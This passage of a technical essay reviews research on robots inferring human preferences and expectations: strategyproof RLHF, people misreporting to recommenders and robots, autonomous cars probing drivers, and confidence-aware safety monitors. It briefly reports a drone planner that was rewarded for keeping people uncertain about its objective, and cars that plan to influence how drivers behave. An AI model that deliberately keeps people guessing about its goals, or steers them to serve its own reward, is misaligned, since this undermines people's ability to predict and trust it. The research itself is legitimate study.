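The median also ignores how far the other preferences are from it. If two people like 18 degrees and one likes 26, the median is 18, and it would still be 18 if the third person liked 19. Whether this is a loss depends on how discomfort grows with distance from a person's preferred temperature. If it grows in proportion to the distance, the median is the best choice, with a total of 8 degrees of discomfort against 10.7 for the average. If it grows with the square of the distance, the median gives a total of 64 and the average only 43. The robot also can't favour someone who feels the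 cold badly because of an illness, since anyone could claim to have one.

### Strategyproof learning from human feedback

A method is *strategyproof* if nobody can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Most recent work on such methods concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system, usually a language model, on people's choices between two outputs. The mathematics resembles that of preference queries, except that many people answer instead of one.

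Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that existing methods reward people for claiming strong preferences about things that don't matter to them. In a household version of their example, Ann cares only about how quiet the robot is and Ben only about how fast it is. One plan is worth 0.5 to each of them, and another is worth 0.75 to Ann and nothing to Ben. If both report honestly, the first plan wins by 1 to 0.75. But if Ann claims to dislike speed as much as she likes quiet, her reported value for the first plan drops to zero, and the second plan wins by 0.75 to 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single person who misreports in this way can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group as a whole.

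They also prove that with k people, any strategyproof method, meaning one where no one gains by lying, achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total welfare in the worst case, even with unlimited data. The proof uses a classic voting theorem that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed person or always choose between the same two options.

To escape this result, they assume that the system can adjust each feature without affecting the others. Their algorithm estimates every person's weights from her answers, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the plan that does best under the least favourable weights that still fit the data. If there are d features and each person answers n questions, nobody can gain more than roughly √(d/n) by lying, multiplied by a factor for how well the questions cover the possible plans. Halving the possible gain therefore takes four times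 as many questions. The loss of welfare, compared with the best plan, is at most of the order of

√(d/k) + k · √(d/n)

again with a factor for coverage. This guarantee suits large crowds better than households. With five features, the first term is 0.07 for a thousand people but 1.3 for three. The proof also relies on the median settling near the average as the crowd grows, which it doesn't do when preferences are lopsided, as with 18, 18 and 26. And real robots can rarely adjust features separately, since moving faster usually means making more noise.

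Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, ask how to combine people's preferences, setting aside how to estimate them. They prove that a system is strategyproof if it settles each decision by a vote that counts only which side each person is on, because then nobody can exaggerate. The median thermostat works in a similar way. If the three people who like 18, 19 and 22 vote on the temperature, a majority wants the room warmer than 18.5 but not warmer than 19.5, so they settle on 19.

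Another strategyproof rule in their paper is random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and does what she wants. The original two housemates would get 22 on some days and 18 on others. If discomfort grows with the square of the distance, their total discomfort is twice what it would be at a constant 20. In the worst case the loss has no limit, because a majority's mild preference can override something a few people care about intensely. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses.

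They also prove that ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's answers, becomes strategyproof in the limit where people answer without noise. This seems to contradict Kleine Buening and colleagues, as well as a result that *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reviews, which says people can gain from misreporting when a system pools their answers. Most of the conflict arises because people whose honest answers are noisy can exaggerate their preferences by answering more consistently. Someone with a mild preference might honestly pick her favourite 60% of the time, a margin of 20 points over the alternative. If she picks it every time, the margin grows to 100 points and she counts five times as much. The two methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues criticise also differ from simple pooling, since one maximises the sum of people's estimated rewards and the other maximises the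 reward of whoever does worst.

Peer prediction and related schemes, described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), instead use payments to draw out truthful opinions when nobody can check them directly. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many applications, and a family probably wouldn't want to pay its members for honest answers about the heating.

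None of these results quite fits a probing robot in a shared home. Kleine Buening and colleagues fix the questions in advance, so early answers can't influence later questions. Echenique and Prasad allow that influence but consider only one person. People may also lie when it doesn't benefit them. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that participants in lab experiments sometimes misreport their preferences even when the mechanism is strategyproof, perhaps because they don't understand or trust it.

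### Answers meant to teach

A person can also choose her answers strategically to help the robot. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) distinguishes a *literal* person, who does what she likes best, from a *pedagogic* one, who does whatever best shows the robot what she likes. The robot can assume that the person is either kind.

In their illustration, the robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and wants to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person uses either route equally often, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts undecided and sees the person take the pavement. Its probability that the grass is forbidden rises to two-thirds if it assumes she is literal, and to one if it assumes she is teaching, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed.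 If she is actually literal and the grass is allowed, the robot that assumed she was teaching is now certain of something false. The opposite mistake, assuming that a teacher is literal, only leaves the robot less sure than it could be.

Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in every game where the person and the robot want the same outcome. In these games, a literal robot with a teacher does at least as well as a robot that expects teaching with a literal person. The proof compares both pairs with a literal robot and a literal person. Replacing the literal person with a teacher can't make the result worse, because teaching is defined as an improvement for a literal robot. Replacing the literal robot with one that expects teaching can't make the result better, because the literal robot's assumption about the person is already correct.

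Milli and Dragan tested this on data from 60 people who moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which reduced their score. In half of the conditions, people were asked only to score well. In the other half, they were told that a learner would watch and that they would earn the learner's points too. As the theorem predicts, the robot that assumed people were teaching did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers. More surprisingly, it also did slightly worse than the literal robot when people were trying to teach, though this difference was not significant. One reason is that people teach inconsistently. The literal model was the best fit for 89.7% of people in the literal condition, but the teaching model was the best fit for only 70.0% of those in the teaching condition. Giving the robot a more accurate mixture of the two models didn't help.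 These results show that a model can predict behaviour better and still lead to worse inferences about what caused it.

The data are indirect evidence about answers to a robot, because they came from a computer task in which people demonstrated routes for another person. The theorem also requires shared goals. In the thermostat example, a literal robot suits the first person because it takes her answer of 26 at face value.

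Other people's motives are harder to classify than hers. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies in which people decided whether to accept proposed splits of money. People who knew that their decisions would train an AI changed them, and *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, by the same researchers, reports that participants gave up earnings by doing so. This looks like teaching, but the researchers didn't ask people for their reasons, and Kool suggests in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* that participants may simply have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

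### Answers that change without any strategy

A person who gives a robot contradictory answers may still be making up her mind rather than trying to steer it. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated people whose preferences settle only after they have answered several questions, such as which of two patients should get a kidney. Some simplified their view along the way, some made it more complex and some replaced it. Keswani and colleagues compared two methods that choose each question for the information it is expected to provide with one that picks questions at random.

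When the cases had few features, the better of the two active methods recovered quickly from the change in preferences and beat random questions. When the cases had many features and preferences changed drastically, both active methods did no better than random questions and sometimes worse. They had chosen their questions based on early answers that no longer held. Active questioning also lost its advantage when the robot's model was badly wrong, for instance when people followed a decision tree but the model was a weighted sum. Ordinary noise in the answers did much less harm.

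An early false answer should do the same kind of damage as an early answer from someone without a settled preference, since the method relies on both as if they were true. Random questions would reduce the damage in either case, but more of them would be needed when people are honest and sure of their preferences. A strategyproof method would help only with false answers, because it gives people a reason to report their preferences truthfully but doesn't help them form those preferences.

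Unsettled answers seem to be common. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent respondents from two RLHF datasets, which reversed the majority's judgement of whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They also found that the inconsistency leaned in particular directions, so a robot can't treat a consistent lean in someone's contradictory answers as proof that she is trying to manipulate it.

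### Evidence that people misreport

The best evidence comes from a music player experiment in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had 750 people listen to songs and told half of them that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. People who were told that the system learned mainly from likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as those told that it learned mainly from listening time. People also behaved differently when they expected recommendations. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said that they adapted their behaviour outside the experiment to steer recommendations, and some said that they ignored songs they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones.

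These people gave false answers to get better results from a system that was supposed to serve them. So even a robot's only user may answer falsely if she expects it to overreact to the truth.

*The art of compensation*, a study of mixed teams of people and machines, cites an economics experiment in which people cheated more against machines than against other people when they could earn money by cheating. This suggests that people are willing to lie to machines, but not necessarily that they would answer questions about their preferences falsely.

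There is less evidence about robots. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) reports a survey of attitudes to imagined situations in which someone misleads a teammate for the greater good. Opinions were sharply divided, but people were somewhat more comfortable with this when the teammate was a robot.

In *Here's What I've Learned* (2021), people answered a real robot's questions in person. The robot asked eight questions, each offering two movements to choose between and an "I don't know" option, and then played back the movement it had learned. The researchers wanted to know whether the questions could also reveal what the robot had learned so far, and they didn't measure misreporting. Participants had little reason to lie, since each was teaching the robot their own preferences and wasn't competing with anyone.

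## Inferring what the person expects of the robot

Better questions would not help the car that nudges, because the experienced driver in that example isn't misleading anyone. The car misjudges her because its response model leaves out what she expects of it, and the most direct repair is to add that. The car then keeps a belief about two hidden things, her type θ and her expectation of the robot φ, and updates both after each reaction:

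b′(θ, φ) ∝ b(θ, φ) · P(h | x, a, θ, φ)

This is the 2016 update with one more variable. *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) used the same kind of joint belief for a robot that learns from a human teacher, with φ standing for how she teaches. In its example, the teacher points to one screw that she considers short, and the robot sorts the rest. The robot can learn more from her choice if she deliberately picked the longest of the short screws than if she picked one at random. A robot that assumes she teaches in a particular way uses a special case of the joint rule, in which its belief about φ never changes.

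### Four kinds of driver instead of two

In the nudge example, φ can take two values. A naive driver has never encountered the car and expects it to keep coming, while an experienced one expects it to back off. Combining these two values with the two types gives four hypotheses. Suppose the car assigns each a probability of 0.25 and the driver then refuses three nudges.

| Driver | Yields to a nudge | Probability after three refusals |
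|---|---|---|
| Defensive, naive | 90% | under 0.001 |
| Defensive, experienced | 30% | 0.22 |
| Assertive, naive | 20% | 0.32 |
| Assertive, experienced | 10% | 0.46 |

The probability of "defensive" is now 0.22, compared with 0.002 under the fixed response model. It would be 0.32 if her experience were already known. If she yields to three nudges out of ten, the joint belief gives "defensive" a probability of 0.51. That is much lower than the 0.82 it would reach if her experience were known, but far better than 0.00004.

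The extra hypotheses reduce the car's confidence only slightly when a driver yields. One yield raises the probability of "defensive" to 0.80, compared with 0.82 under the fixed model. The reduction is larger when a naive assertive driver refuses to yield three times, which leaves the probability that she is assertive at only 0.78. The extra hypotheses also lower the expected information gain about her type from the first nudge, from 0.40 bits to 0.16, so the car that nudges only when the expected gain exceeds 0.2 bits would stay in its lane.

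Ghose and colleagues use a shortcut that looks similar. Their planner stores several policies (ways a person might act) for each goal and scores an action by its average probability under them. A designer could store naive and experienced driving as separate policies. But the planner weights the policies equally at every step, however badly each has predicted so far, so it never infers which one the person is following. In the nudge example, it would predict that defensive drivers refuse 40% of the time and assertive ones 85%, and three refusals would leave the probability that she is defensive at 0.09. The joint belief does better because each refusal also counts as evidence that she is experienced.

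### Telling experience from assertiveness

The hardest drivers to tell apart are the experienced defensive one, who yields 30% of the time, and the naive assertive one, who yields 20%. If the driver is the defensive one, each nudge provides on average only 0.04 bits of evidence for the correct type, and the car would need more than a hundred nudges to reach odds of 20 to 1. If learning had brought the defensive driver's rate down to 20%, no number of nudges could tell the two apart.

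*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that any behaviour fits any reward if nothing is assumed about how a person turns what she wants into what she does. Preferring simple explanations does not help, because someone who pursues a goal competently behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and always picks the worst way to get it, and the two descriptions are about equally complex. Watching her in more situations does not help either. The car with four hypotheses avoids this problem only because its designers assumed that drivers act sensibly on what they expect, which they could not have established by observation alone.

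Once a designer makes that assumption, varied observations become useful. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that one person's behaviour in a single environment doesn't determine her reward, but that her behaviour in two environments can, provided her reward stays the same and the environments respond differently enough to the same action. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that a learner who can choose the environments needs relatively few. For the car, this means finding a situation where the driver has the same type but no reason to expect a retreat.

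Her reactions to human drivers are the safest evidence of whether she is defensive or assertive. When a human driver nudges in ahead of her, what she knows about robots shouldn't matter, so she should yield 90% of the time if she is defensive and 20% if she is assertive. Suppose she has refused to yield to the car three times, and it then sees her let a human driver in. The probability that she is defensive rises from 0.22 to 0.56, and a second such yield raises it to 0.85. By then the car would also assign a 94% probability to her being experienced, because a driver who gives way to people but not to the car has probably learned something about the car.

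Some evidence suggests that the difference lies in what people expect. *In the driver's mind* (2024) points out that Soni and colleagues and Trende and colleagues, who found smaller gaps in front of automated cars, had both told drivers how such cars behave. Studies that told drivers nothing, including the paper's own overtaking experiment, found no significant difference. The paper offers this explanation as a hypothesis, and a comparison across studies can't support much more than that.

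The comparison with human drivers can also mislead. Alhuraish and colleagues warn that the Waymo keeps a larger gap ahead of itself, which may give people room to cut in closely, so the two situations may differ in more than who is driving. People may also treat machines worse for reasons other than expectation, as the Americans did in the economic games. A driver who feels no guilt about pushing past a robot would seem to have experience with robots even if she had never met one before.

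Earlier encounters with the same person are just as informative, if the car can recognise her. She was naive by definition at their first meeting, so a yield then is as informative as a yield to a human driver now. But if the car remembers her reactions, she has a reason to deceive it, because a refusal today would influence it at later meetings. Recording only how often they have met would avoid most of that problem and still let the car choose which yield rates to use.

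The car could also try a probe in which she doesn't expect it to back down, for instance by moving across earlier and more steadily than usual. If she believes it will complete the merge, she reacts as a naive driver would, and the probe again yields 0.40 bits of information. But an assertive driver would still refuse to yield four times out of five, and one looking at her phone wouldn't react at all. The car must therefore be able to abandon the move at any moment, with room for both vehicles, even if she does nothing. That limits how often the probe can work, because a driver who has seen the car abandon a few firm merges will expect it to abandon the next.

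Chakravarty and colleagues build such a limit into their planner. For each way in which the driver might behave, it simulates a set of futures, averages the cost of the worst few per cent, and rules out any action for which that average exceeds a threshold. This measure, conditional value-at-risk, is stricter than an ordinary average, but it relies on a model of behaviour that is fixed in advance. If that model overestimates how readily people brake, the planner may underestimate the danger of a firm probe. Robots that touch people need even gentler probes. The review *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025) suggests that a robot slightly turn an object it is carrying with a person, within strict safety limits, to see which way the person wants to go.

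### Fast strategies and slow rules

The four hypotheses describe a driver at one moment. They leave out how a naive driver becomes an experienced one, and that the car's own retreats are what teach her. Sagheb and colleagues, whose drivers gave way less and less over 36 encounters, include both in what they call a unified framework. With x, a and h again standing for the physical state, the robot's action and the person's reaction, their model of the person has three parts:

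h = π(x, z)

z′ = g_s(x, a, h, z, φ)

φ′ = g_l(x, a, h, φ)

In the first line, she acts on a current strategy z, such as driving defensively. In the second, the strategy can change quickly in response to the robot, following rules φ, such as "slow down if the car merges, otherwise accelerate". In the third, these rules change too, but slowly. After many merges, she may replace the rule with "speed up before it gets across".

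The robot can see x but has to infer z and φ, which makes this a mixed-observability Markov decision process. It keeps a belief about z and φ and looks for the policy that maximizes its total reward over the whole series of encounters. That policy accounts for the fact that a successful merge today can lower the total reward if it teaches the driver to block the next ten.

The paper's z and φ don't correspond exactly to type and expectation. φ is a set of rules for responding, which will usually reflect what the person expects of the robot, though that expectation need not be stated in them. z can change within an encounter, whereas a type is stable. The meanings of z and φ also vary between the experiments, and they match the terms of the nudge example only in the drone study.

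| Experiment | z, the fast part | φ, the slow part |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated chase | Where the person hides | How she picks the next hiding place |
| Simulated robot arm | Which object she reaches for | How she picks the next object |
| Drone study | Her reward, which is her type | What she thinks the drone's reward is, which is her expectation |

Earlier methods are special cases of the framework, without its slow part. In the Stackelberg model, the person sees the robot's next actions, z equals those actions, and φ is removed. Nothing is hidden, so the robot only has to find the plan to which the person's best response suits it. The person expects exactly what the robot plans to do, without having had to learn it. The other main family of methods, which learns a hidden strategy from data, keeps z but holds φ constant. It assumes that the robot will find out everything hidden at its next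 step, so the robot has no reason to probe.

The car with four hypotheses is also a simplification, because it treats φ as hidden but constant. That is reasonable during one merge but wrong over a month of commuting.

### What the simulations and user studies found

In the first simulation, a driver and a car met on a highway 100 times, and the car again tried to slow her down without a crash. The driver began as the follower in the Stackelberg game. If the car merged in front of her in more than three of the last six encounters, she became the leader, who acts first and expects the car to respond. After a crash, she became the follower again. The car with the full framework allowed her less progress (t(99) = −10.73), had fewer collisions (t(99) = −16.01) and earned more reward (t(99) = 14.42) than a car that used the fixed Stackelberg model, all with p < 0.001.

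These differences are large, but the full framework had an advantage it wouldn't have on a road. Its φ had two values, leading and following, and the simulated driver switched between exactly those two.

The second set of simulations used the learned-strategy method as the baseline. Fifty simulated people each met the robot 100 times in a chase around a circle, an overtaking task where the person changes lanes, and a task where robot and person reach for objects on a table. The baseline learned people's current rules well enough but had to start again whenever they changed. The full framework influenced people more often in all three tasks (t(49) = −6.5, −10.9 and −4.4, all p < 0.001).

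Sagheb and colleagues first tested a simplified planner with real people. The planner, called One-Step, looks ahead to just one update of its belief. The 11 people who had walked across a drone's path 25 times while it used the Stackelberg model did the same with One-Step. In this version, the drone's reward included a term for keeping people uncertain about its objective. In practice, the drone switched at random between backing off only when a person was very close and backing off from further away. It spent less time in reverse than the Stackelberg drone (t(327) = 13.02, p < 0.001), though the test treats hundreds of crossings by 11 people as independent. One-Step used its model of people's expectations to keep them uncertain, which is different from using it to interpret what they do.

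The 20-person driving study compared a car using the full framework, solved almost exactly, with two cars using the Stackelberg model, one with added noise and one without. Each driver encountered each car 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. The type of car affected drivers' progress in both settings (F = 97.7 on the highway, F = 25.9 at the intersection), and drivers made less progress alongside the full-framework car than alongside either of the others (p < 0.001). The full-framework car also had fewer collisions than both others at the intersection, but about as many as the noisy car on the highway (p = 0.87). Drivers said they changed what they were doing more because of the full-framework car.

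Neither study checked whether the robot's beliefs about people were correct. The robot's influence on people is some evidence that they were, since a robot with badly wrong beliefs would presumably have trouble planning around people. But a robot can also keep its influence by being unpredictable, and drivers did find this car the hardest to predict. For a robot that probes to learn someone's type, the experiments show that planning around adaptation is possible, but not whether it makes the inference more accurate.

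### Predicting where someone will walk

*AToM* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing inference, because it measures how well the robot predicts people. The name stands for adaptive theory of mind, after the psychologists' term for the ability to infer what others think and intend. The robot assumes that a person walking near it has a small mental model of the scene, in which she and the robot each try to reach a goal with little effort while keeping their distance from each other and from obstacles. The model describes each of them by a top speed and a preferred distance. Her own two values are her type, and the two she ascribes to the robot are her expectation of it.

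The robot solves this imagined game for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing only their own path. From the solution, the robot predicts where she will walk and where she thinks it will go. It then compares both predictions with what happened and corrects the numbers with an unscented Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking hidden quantities that change over time. Unlike the Stackelberg model, this game allows her to be wrong about the robot, because it leaves out the robot's real plan.

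In simulation, Liao and colleagues compared *AToM* with four other predictors. One assumes that people keep their speed and direction, one treats people as if goals attracted them and obstacles repelled them, and two are neural networks trained on recordings of pedestrians. Over eight rounds, the simulated people moved faster and came closer, or in one case slowed down. *AToM* had the lowest prediction error and was the only method whose error fell over the rounds. Robots that used the constant-speed predictor or one of the neural networks took shorter detours than robots that used *AToM*, but they passed much closer to people.

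The third scenario was a narrow doorway, where the simulated person went from cautious to cooperative to pushy over 15 rounds. With the attraction-and-repulsion model, the robot collided with her in seven rounds, when she was moving fast or meant to go first and the model failed to predict her path. In one case the model predicted that she would walk straight towards the wall and turn sharply there, so the robot went first and hit her. With *AToM*, the robot recognised when she meant to go first and waited. None of the four baselines adapts to a person between rounds, so part of this advantage may come simply from adapting, rather than from modelling what she expects.

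Ten people then met a real robot at a doorway 20 times each, without a collision. Liao and colleagues tested no other predictor with them, so it is hard to say how much *AToM* contributed. Participants adapted differently. One always went first after the fifth round, while another went first in rounds 6 to 11 but gave way again after round 15. A model in which experience only makes people pushier would have mispredicted the second participant.

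Liao and colleagues also report that the path people supposedly expected the robot to take became more accurate over the rounds, and take this as a sign that people's beliefs improved. This is weak evidence because the filter fits that path to the robot's actual movements, so it would become more accurate even if the person had learned nothing.

### Wrong one level up

All these methods replace an assumption about how people react with an assumption about how their reactions change, and the new assumption can be wrong too. In the car's four-hypothesis model, experienced defensive drivers yield 30% of the time. If they yield only 15% of the time, the closest hypothesis is "assertive, naive", and the car's belief converges on it with near certainty. The car mistakes defensive drivers for assertive ones when they yield less than about 25% of the time, compared with 58% under the fixed response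 model. The extra hypotheses therefore prevent this error for many more defensive drivers, but not for those who have learned the most.

The lower boundary also creates a new error. First-time assertive drivers who are twice as noisy as the car assumes yield 33% of the time. The fixed model still classifies them correctly, but the joint model fits them better as "defensive, experienced" and converges on that classification with enough nudges.

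Adding more hypotheses would move these boundaries but not remove them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider it practically impossible for a simple model to capture fully how people's preferences lead to their behaviour. A model of how that behaviour changes with experience is even harder to get right. *AToM* lets its estimates drift at random instead of assuming a direction of change, so it cannot predict how experience will change someone and can only adjust its estimates after she has changed.

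A robot can instead learn from data how people learn. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, did this for people who steer a robot arm with hand gestures while learning how it moves. They trained a neural network on 12 people's first attempts rather than assume that people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, because people are known to ignore some observations and misjudge others. They did assume that each movement was roughly the best one given what the person then believed about the arm. The arm then used the network to teach ten other people, who steered it significantly better than when they learned unaided (p = 0.001).

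That is encouraging, but the learners wanted to understand the arm and had nothing to gain by exploiting it. The network is also specific to its task, so a car would need recordings of drivers getting used to that car. Researchers also can't directly observe what a person expected, so Tian and colleagues had to judge their participants' understanding by how well they steered. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), whose car in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* tracks both z and φ, point out that the two can't be uniquely recovered from actions alone.

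The data have to come from repeated encounters with the same people, which few researchers have recorded, and the car will not have encountered most drivers on a given road before. A better starting probability can make up for some of this. In a city where such cars have run for years, the car might start with a probability of 0.9, instead of 0.5, that a driver is "experienced". Three refusals would then leave "defensive" at 0.30, close to the 0.32 for a driver known to be experienced. But the starting probability would have to be revised as the fleet spread and whenever the company changed how its cars behave.

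Planning also takes a lot of computation. Each of the 100 encounters in the highway simulation lasted 120 time steps, so a robot that optimizes for all of them has to plan over 12,000. The problem grows with the number of people. Five nearby drivers have 32 possible combinations of types if there are two hypotheses per driver, and 1,024 if there are four. Sagheb and colleagues tested one robot with one person at a time and say it isn't yet clear which simplifications would work for several people. The humanoid review describes the usual compromise, which is to update the belief with a fast filter and plan only a short way ahead. A planner like that can account for what a driver already expects, but not for how this merge will change what she expects at the next one.

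## Detecting a failed model and planning for deception

A car that infers what each driver expects of it still works from a list of hypotheses, and drivers can learn things not on it. The car can watch for signs that its model is failing and drive more cautiously when it finds them. It can also plan its movements so that a driver who deliberately misleads it can't cause a collision.

### A number for how well the model fits

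The exponential response model needs only one more factor to express doubt:

P(h | x, a, θ, β) ∝ exp(β · R(x, a, h; θ))

If β is zero, every reaction is equally likely, regardless of reward. If β is large, the person almost always chooses the reaction with the highest reward. Researchers used to call β a rationality coefficient, but Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, reinterpreted it as *model confidence*. Suppose a person walks around a coffee spill that a robot doesn't know about. Her detour is sensible, but it looks erratic to the robot, which expected her to walk straight to her goal. A low estimate of β means only that the model predicts her poorly.

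The robot keeps a belief over about ten values of β and updates it by Bayes' rule, jointly with θ if there are only a few types. The lower β seems to be, the more widely the robot spreads its predictions and the more room it leaves. It also gives observations less weight as they age, because a model that fits someone now may soon stop fitting.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. When people had to avoid the spill, the quadcopter that estimated β generally kept further away from them than two quadcopters with β fixed, one at a very low value and one at a high value, and it still reached its goal sooner. When the model was complete, all three performed similarly. The people in the recordings could not react to the quadcopter, and the method assumes that people never react to the robot.

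That assumption is too restrictive for merging, where each driver's choice depends on the other's. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, therefore have the robot estimate β together with the person's role. A *follower* responds to the robot's plan, as in the Stackelberg model, and a *leader* counts on the robot to respond to hers:

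follower: P(h | a) ∝ exp(β · R(h, a))

leader: P(h) ∝ exp(β · R(h, a*(h)))

Here h and a are the person's and the robot's plans for the next two seconds, and a*(h) is the robot's best response to h. The person's role is a simple form of φ, since a leader expects the robot to adjust to her and a follower expects it to carry on.

The robot has six hypotheses, one for each combination of two roles and three values of β (0.1, 1 and 20). It uses them to set the limits of a *safety monitor*, which takes over from the planner when a collision is about to become unavoidable. At each step the robot discards any future path of the other car whose probability is below about 0.001, and the monitor guards only against the range of steering and acceleration in the remaining paths. If β is low for both roles, the robot can discard almost no paths, so the monitor again guards against everything the other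 car could physically do.

Tian and colleagues simulated 20 encounters with each kind of driver at a roundabout and 20 on a highway. They compared their monitor with one that always guards against everything, and neither allowed a collision. With drivers who followed the model, their monitor took over at a rate of 4.7 at the roundabout and 9.2 on the highway, compared with 23.3 and 28.3 for the other monitor. With a distracted driver who never changed her steering or acceleration, the two rates were nearly the same (41.7 and 42.1 at the roundabout), as they should be, because the model is no use for predicting such a driver.

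Removing either β or the roles made the method worse. Without β, the robot collided with the distracted driver in 25% of roundabout encounters. Without the roles, there were no collisions, but the monitor took over about as often as the one that guards against everything, even with drivers who behaved exactly as the full model predicts. If a model assumes that people ignore the robot, a driver who makes room for it looks erratic. A reaction that the designers left out can therefore show up as low confidence, which is encouraging for probing.

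The team also replayed 200 recorded interactions between human drivers. Their monitor flagged fewer interactions as unsafe than the worst-case monitor did, but it still flagged some that human drivers had considered acceptable.

### Why the experienced driver raises no alarm

In the nudge example, the car fails to detect the unmodelled reaction. Its original yield rates, 90% for defensive drivers and 20% for assertive ones, correspond to β = 1. At β = 0, both types yield half the time. An experienced defensive driver yields 30% of the time, which is 0.12 bits from the 50% rate at β = 0 but only 0.04 bits from the 20% assertive rate at β = 1, so her behaviour counts as evidence that she is assertive and that the model fits.

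Suppose the car starts with equal probabilities for both types and both values of β, and she yields to 30 nudges out of 100. The car then assigns 99% probability to its model being right and more than 99% to her being assertive. Including β helps at first, but the benefit wears off as the nudges add up. After three refusals, the probability of "defensive" is 0.17, compared with 0.002 under the fixed response model, because the car still assigns some probability to its model being useless.

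A finer scale for β would not help either. In this model, defensive drivers yield at least half the time and assertive drivers at most half, whatever the value of β. Anyone who yields less than half the time is therefore classed as assertive, and β only describes how consistently they act that way. The experienced defensive driver exactly matches an assertive driver with β = 0.61.

Even an ideal detector, told in advance to look for a yield rate of 30%, would be slow. Odds of 20 to 1 require log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits of evidence, and at 0.0406 bits per nudge the detector needs

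4.32 / 0.0406 ≈ 106 nudges.

At one nudge per working day, that takes 21 weeks. A driver who yielded at random half the time would be 0.32 bits from the nearest type, so the car could reach the same odds in about 13 nudges. A detector that gives old observations less weight, like the one Fisac and colleagues use, might never collect enough evidence about the experienced driver.

A belief only ranks the types on the list. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) points out that even a belief concentrated on one type doesn't show that the person is of that type. In *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019) developed a way to test the leading hypothesis directly. An agent repeatedly generates the actions that its hypothesis predicts, scores them against the actions it has observed, and rejects the hypothesis if the observed ones would be very unusual.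 Any such test is still limited by how much evidence the person's reactions contain. A conventional test with a 5% false-alarm rate would need about 110 nudges for an 80% chance of telling a yield rate of 30% from one of 20%.

In their experiments, the test was often close to 100% accurate when the other agent ignored the tester's actions. When the agents reacted to each other, the test missed many wrong hypotheses, because some were wrong only about situations that never came up. It caught significantly more of them when the tester acted at random. This is a reason for a probing car to vary its probes, since repeating the same nudge tests only one of the model's predictions.

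Failing to detect the model's error is mostly harmless for avoiding collisions. The model predicts that this driver will hold her speed 80% of the time and she does so 70% of the time, so the car leaves her roughly the right amount of room. The error matters when the car uses the type it inferred for her to predict something else, such as how she will react when she has no reason to expect the car to back off.

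### Comparing a driver with her own past

A car that recognises her could compare her current behaviour with her past behaviour. If she yielded to 90% of nudges when they first met and now yields to 30%, each nudge provides 1.49 bits of evidence that her behaviour has changed, and the car reaches 20-to-1 odds after about three nudges instead of 106. It can then use her first encounters to judge her type.

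This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that both rates are known and that she changed all at once. If the car compared each week only with the week before, it could miss a gradual change, so it needs a fixed record of her earliest reactions to any such car, not just to this one. Even that record would show no change if she had learned from a friend before meeting any of the cars, or meant to deceive them from the start, because she might refuse from the first meeting onwards. A shared record for the whole fleet would reveal what drivers had learned from other cars in it, but would also give them more to gain from a misleading refusal.

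Detecting a change in a driver's behavior doesn't reveal its cause. She may have learned that the car retreats, lost patience with it or started a job with stricter hours. But the size of the change is evidence of how she behaved before. If an assertive driver's yield rate falls from 20% to 10%, each nudge provides only 0.05 bits of evidence, so the car would need about 82 nudges to detect the change. A change that is obvious after three nudges suggests that the driver used to yield.

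Roboticists already use change detection over much shorter periods. In *Multipolicy Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving via Changepoint-based Behavior Prediction*, Galceran, Cunningham and colleagues apply it to the last 30 seconds of each nearby car's movements. Their software divides this history into segments and looks for the policy, such as following a lane, changing lanes or turning, that best explains each segment. It simulates every policy with its best-fitting settings, measures how far the observed path departs from the simulated one, and penalises policies with more adjustable settings. In tests on 67 trajectories from about three and a half hours of real traffic, the software identified the right policy with over 85% accuracy once a car had completed half its manoeuvre.

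The same software flags a vehicle as anomalous if no policy explains its history well or if the policy that best explains it keeps changing. It correctly flagged two bicycles that entered an intersection from the pavement and a bus that took a very wide turn, and it did not flag three ordinary cars. It also would not flag a driver who holds her speed beside a merging car, because her driving exactly matches the lane-following policy. To detect that she has learned to do this, the software would have to compare encounters weeks apart.

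### Working backwards from a collision

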